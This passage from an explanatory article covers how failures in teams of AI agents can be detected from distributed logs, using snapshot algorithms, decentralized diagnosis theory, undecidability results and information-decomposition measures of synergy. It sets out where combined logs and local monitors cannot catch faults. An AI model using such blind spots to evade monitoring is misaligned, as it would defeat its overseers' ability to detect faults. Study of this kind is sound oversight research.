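3. A process that has already recorded its state when a marker arrives records the contents of that channel. These are the messages that arrived on it after the process recorded its state and before the marker.
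4. Once markers have arrived on every channel, the processes send in their records and someone assembles them.

Suppose B starts the snapshot just after A has sent the 20 credits. B records its balance of 40 and sends a marker to A. When the marker arrives, A records 40 and sends a marker back. Channels deliver messages in order, so the credits reach B before A's marker does, and B records them as in transit. The total is 40 + 20 + 40 = 100.

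Even a consistent snapshot may show a state that never occurred. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through this state on the way from its actual state at the start of the algorithm to that at the end. This guarantee is enough to detect stable properties, which stay true once they become true. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the system is deadlocked when the algorithm finishes. If it shows none, there was no deadlock when the algorithm started, though one may have arisen since.

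Overspending is a stable property if the monitor counts all past purchases and ignores refunds, so a snapshot can reliably show that agents have exceeded a shared budget. It can't reliably show that two agents had the same file open at once, because the algorithm might record agent A while it has the file open and agent B a moment later, after A has closed the file and B has opened it.

Software that carries messages between agents could run this algorithm if it delivers every message in order. It should handle the markers itself, because a marker in a model's context could change the model's behavior. A bigger difficulty is that agents also change things outside the system. A website that an agent has just edited won't record its state when a marker arrives, and another company's agents may not cooperate. Investigators can still apply the condition n ≥ m to old logs by rejecting any reconstruction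 in which an agent has received a message that nobody has yet sent.

### Separate alarms or combined logs

Engineers use the theory of discrete-event systems to check, before a system runs, whether its observers can detect a fault. They describe the system as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another. A diagnoser is a program that infers from the events it can observe whether a fault has occurred.

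Suppose a router sends requests alternately to servers 1 and 2, starting with server 1. After a fault, it sends every request to server 1. Each server logs only its own requests, without times. Server 1's log looks the same as in a longer healthy run, and server 2's log looks the same as in a shorter one. Comparing the two counts reveals the fault within two requests, because server 1 is never more than one request ahead in a healthy run. (The comparison has to use counts from the same moment, or a healthy system could look faulty.)

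Qiu and Kumar (2006), in *Decentralized failure diagnosis of discrete event systems*, call a system codiagnosable if, for each failure, at least one diagnoser detects it within a bounded delay without communicating with the other diagnosers or a coordinator. The system in this example isn't codiagnosable, although the fault is diagnosable from the joint view. A clock could make it codiagnosable. If the router received at least one request every second, server 2 could raise the alarm after slightly more than two seconds without a request.

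Qiu and Kumar's algorithms test for codiagnosability in time polynomial in the size of the model. The test is now routine enough that a software library has a built-in function for it, which *Decentralized Diagnosis* describes.

If separate alarms aren't enough, the local sites can report to a coordinator. Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis (2000) describe three protocols for this in *Coordinated decentralized protocols for failure diagnosis of discrete event systems*. Each protocol specifies what information the sites produce, when they communicate and how the coordinator decides. Under certain assumptions, the protocols can diagnose every type of failure that a single diagnoser with all the observations could. Engineers can check in advance whether a system meets the conditions for each protocol.

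In the server example, each site would only need to send its count, but messages can't always replace a central observer. Sengupta (1999), in *Diagnosis and Communication in Distributed Systems*, identifies systems that a central diagnoser can diagnose even though no scheme of messages between local diagnosers could reproduce the information the central diagnoser has.

Separate logs can lose the order of events. Tripakis (2004), in *Distributed Observation Problems*, gives an example with two events, a and b, which different observers record. For instance, a could be one agent deleting a file and b another agent confirming that a backup exists. Deleting the file first is a failure, and confirming first is safe. In either case, one log contains a single deletion and the other a single confirmation, so someone who combines the logs afterwards can't tell the two runs apart, though a single observer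 of both events could. Accurate timestamps would solve the problem, and so would a trace showing that the confirmation caused the deletion.

### What no algorithm can check

Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, proved that no algorithm can always determine in advance whether the combined logs of two or more observers will be enough to tell every healthy run from a failing one. For a single observer, such an algorithm exists. The problem assumes that each observer keeps a complete log and sends it to a central point after the run. It also assumes that the possible runs and the healthy runs each form a regular language, which means that a machine with finitely many states can recognise them.

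The original proof uses a puzzle called Post's Correspondence Problem. Each domino has a word on top and a word below, and the player tries to line up dominoes, reusing them as needed, so that the top and bottom rows spell the same text. No algorithm can decide for every set of dominoes whether this is possible. An algorithm that could always tell whether combined logs are sufficient would also solve this puzzle, so no such algorithm can exist.

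Several similar problems have different answers:

| Problem | Communication | What the observers must do | Can an algorithm always check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codiagnosability (Qiu and Kumar) | None | One detects each fault within a bounded delay | Yes |
| "At least one can tell" (Tripakis and Rudie) | None | One correctly classifies each finished run, healthy or failing | Yes |
| Joint observability (Tripakis) | Complete logs go to a central point after the run | The central point correctly classifies each run | No, with two or more observers |

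The second problem is stricter than the first on healthy runs. The two thermometers in the fire example can solve the first problem but not the second, because neither can establish that both rooms are safe. Tripakis and Rudie give an upper limit on the time needed to check their condition, which is proportional to

p^(n+2) × m^(n+1),

where n is the number of observers, p the number of states in the model of all possible runs and m the number in the model of healthy runs. If both models have ten states, this is 10⁷ for two observers and 10²³ for ten. A check can therefore be possible in principle but far too slow for a large team of agents.

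Sengupta and Tripakis (2002), in *Decentralized diagnosability of regular languages is undecidable*, prove a separate result about diagnosers that communicate and must identify a fault within a bounded number of steps. *New Results for Joint Diagnosability of Self-observed Distributed Discrete Event Systems* considers components that keep their observations private, much as companies do. It proves that diagnosability is undecidable for these systems too if nobody can observe the communication between components. It also offers a partial test. A system that passes is diagnosable, but one that fails may be too.

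Undecidability means that no method works for every system. Engineers may still be able to prove that combined logs are sufficient for a particular system, as in the server example, and investigators can still compare logs after a failure.

### Agents without a reliable model

The diagnosis theorems require a model of everything the system might do and a definition of the fault. Engineers can usually provide both for a factory machine. This is harder for a language-model agent, which can write almost any text, may behave differently after an update, and may fail in ways nobody anticipated. *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (Liu et al., 2006) extends codiagnosability to systems that behave randomly, but engineers would still need a model of that randomness.

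The software around the agents is easier to model, because it handles a limited set of events such as handoffs, approvals and purchases. An engineer could use the theory to check whether local alarms would catch every unapproved purchase. It would be much harder to specify every way a report can mislead its readers.

Tripakis also proved a result that doesn't need a model of the agents. Suppose that whenever no observer records both of two neighbouring events, those events can happen in either order. Combined logs are then sufficient exactly when a single observer of all the recorded events could judge every run and swapping such a pair never changes the verdict. An algorithm can check both conditions. The result covers the case where engineers know nothing about the system and treat every sequence of events as possible.

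For example, the rule "the team may make at most three purchases" passes this test if each agent's log records its own purchases, because the order of the purchases doesn't matter. The rule "confirm the backup before deleting the file" fails unless one observer records both events. Engineers could therefore use the test to decide which logs need a common clock, though they would still need a precise rule and complete logs.

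### Measuring synergy

Often the logs provide only a probability that something has gone wrong. Partial information decomposition measures how that evidence is spread across them. It divides the information that two records, X_1 and X_2, carry about an outcome F into four parts:

I(X_1, X_2; F) = redundant + unique to X_1 + unique to X_2 + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either record, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together.

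Suppose two agents each have an independent 50 percent chance of booking the last seat on a flight, and the failure is a double booking. Each agent's log alone carries 0.311 bits of information about the failure, and the two together carry 0.811. One common method sets the redundant information equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, here 0.311, which leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. Another method might count nothing as redundant because the agents chose independently. Each log would then have 0.311 bits of unique information, leaving 0.189 bits of synergy.

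Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the ambiguity arises because there are four unknown parts and only three equations. Researchers have proposed several ways to resolve it, but some of the properties they want a solution to have are incompatible. The two-coin example avoids the problem because neither record carries any information alone.

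Riedl and Rosas also point out that redundancy makes a system robust, while synergy is fragile. This applies to evidence too: if two logs contain the same warning, investigators can lose one log and still have the warning, but in the coin example, losing either record destroys all the evidence.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the size of the group. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total could swing around the target, so they had to find different roles.

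Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The first had plain instructions. The second gave each agent a persona, with a name, job and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

Riedl first converted each guess into its difference from an equal share of the target and sorted the results into two bins, low and high. Three measures then tested whether the group was more than a collection of individuals:

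- **Pairs.** How much synergistic information do two agents' current guesses carry about their next pair of guesses? The group's score is the median over all 45 pairs.
- **The whole group.** Does the group's current error predict its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do? If V_t is the error in round t and X_k,t is agent k's guess, the score is I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+1). A positive score indicates synergy, but redundancy between agents can make it negative even when synergy exists.
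- **Triplets.** How well do three agents' guesses predict the group's next error, and how much does the third agent add to the best pair?

Small samples can make unrelated data look informative, so Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data. On the pair measure, 37 percent of the plain groups showed significant synergy, as did 44 percent of the persona groups and 18 percent of those told to think about others. On the whole-group measure, about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the usual significance test, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance, but tests that combined all the groups were highly significant. This measure therefore gives evidence of synergy across the whole set of experiments but wouldn't show which groups had it.

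Triplets predicted the group's error only in the third condition, and even there the third agent added almost no predictive information beyond the best pair. Riedl concludes that thinking about others made the groups more stable, mainly by aligning pairs of agents with the common goal. But success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination, which suggests that groups need both different roles and a shared aim.

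The results depend partly on the method. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins and removed simple time trends, the pair measure showed synergy in the first two conditions but not the third. When Riedl instead removed the behaviour expected from agents that ignore one another, only the third condition showed synergy. Riedl considers the second test stricter, but the reversal makes it hard to rank the conditions with confidence.

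Riedl also tested four other models. Three of them solved the task in 51 to 75 percent of groups, depending on the condition, while the small Llama 3.1 8B never exceeded 14 percent. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned endlessly because their local views seemed contradictory. One agent's history showed that 8 was too low and 9 too high, with no whole number in between. The joint view would have resolved the contradiction by showing that the other agents' guesses had changed too. Riedl reduced the problem by telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

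These experiments show that researchers can measure dependence between agents without a model of how the agents work. They don't test whether the measures can detect failures. Synergy isn't a fault in itself, and a score calculated over many rounds can't show what went wrong in one of them. A company with many past runs, labelled as healthy or failing, could use the same mathematics to learn which logs are worth combining.

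Anyone applying the theory must choose carefully what to measure, because, as Riedl and Rosas note, it doesn't specify what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or over what period. The number of terms in a full decomposition grows so quickly that it is impractical for six or more sources, so researchers often examine small subsets. This can miss a failure that depends on every agent. Suppose ten agents each have an independent 50 percent chance of changing a setting, and the system fails if the number of changes is odd. Any nine agents' logs contain no information about whether the system fails, so a search through pairs and triplets would find nothing.
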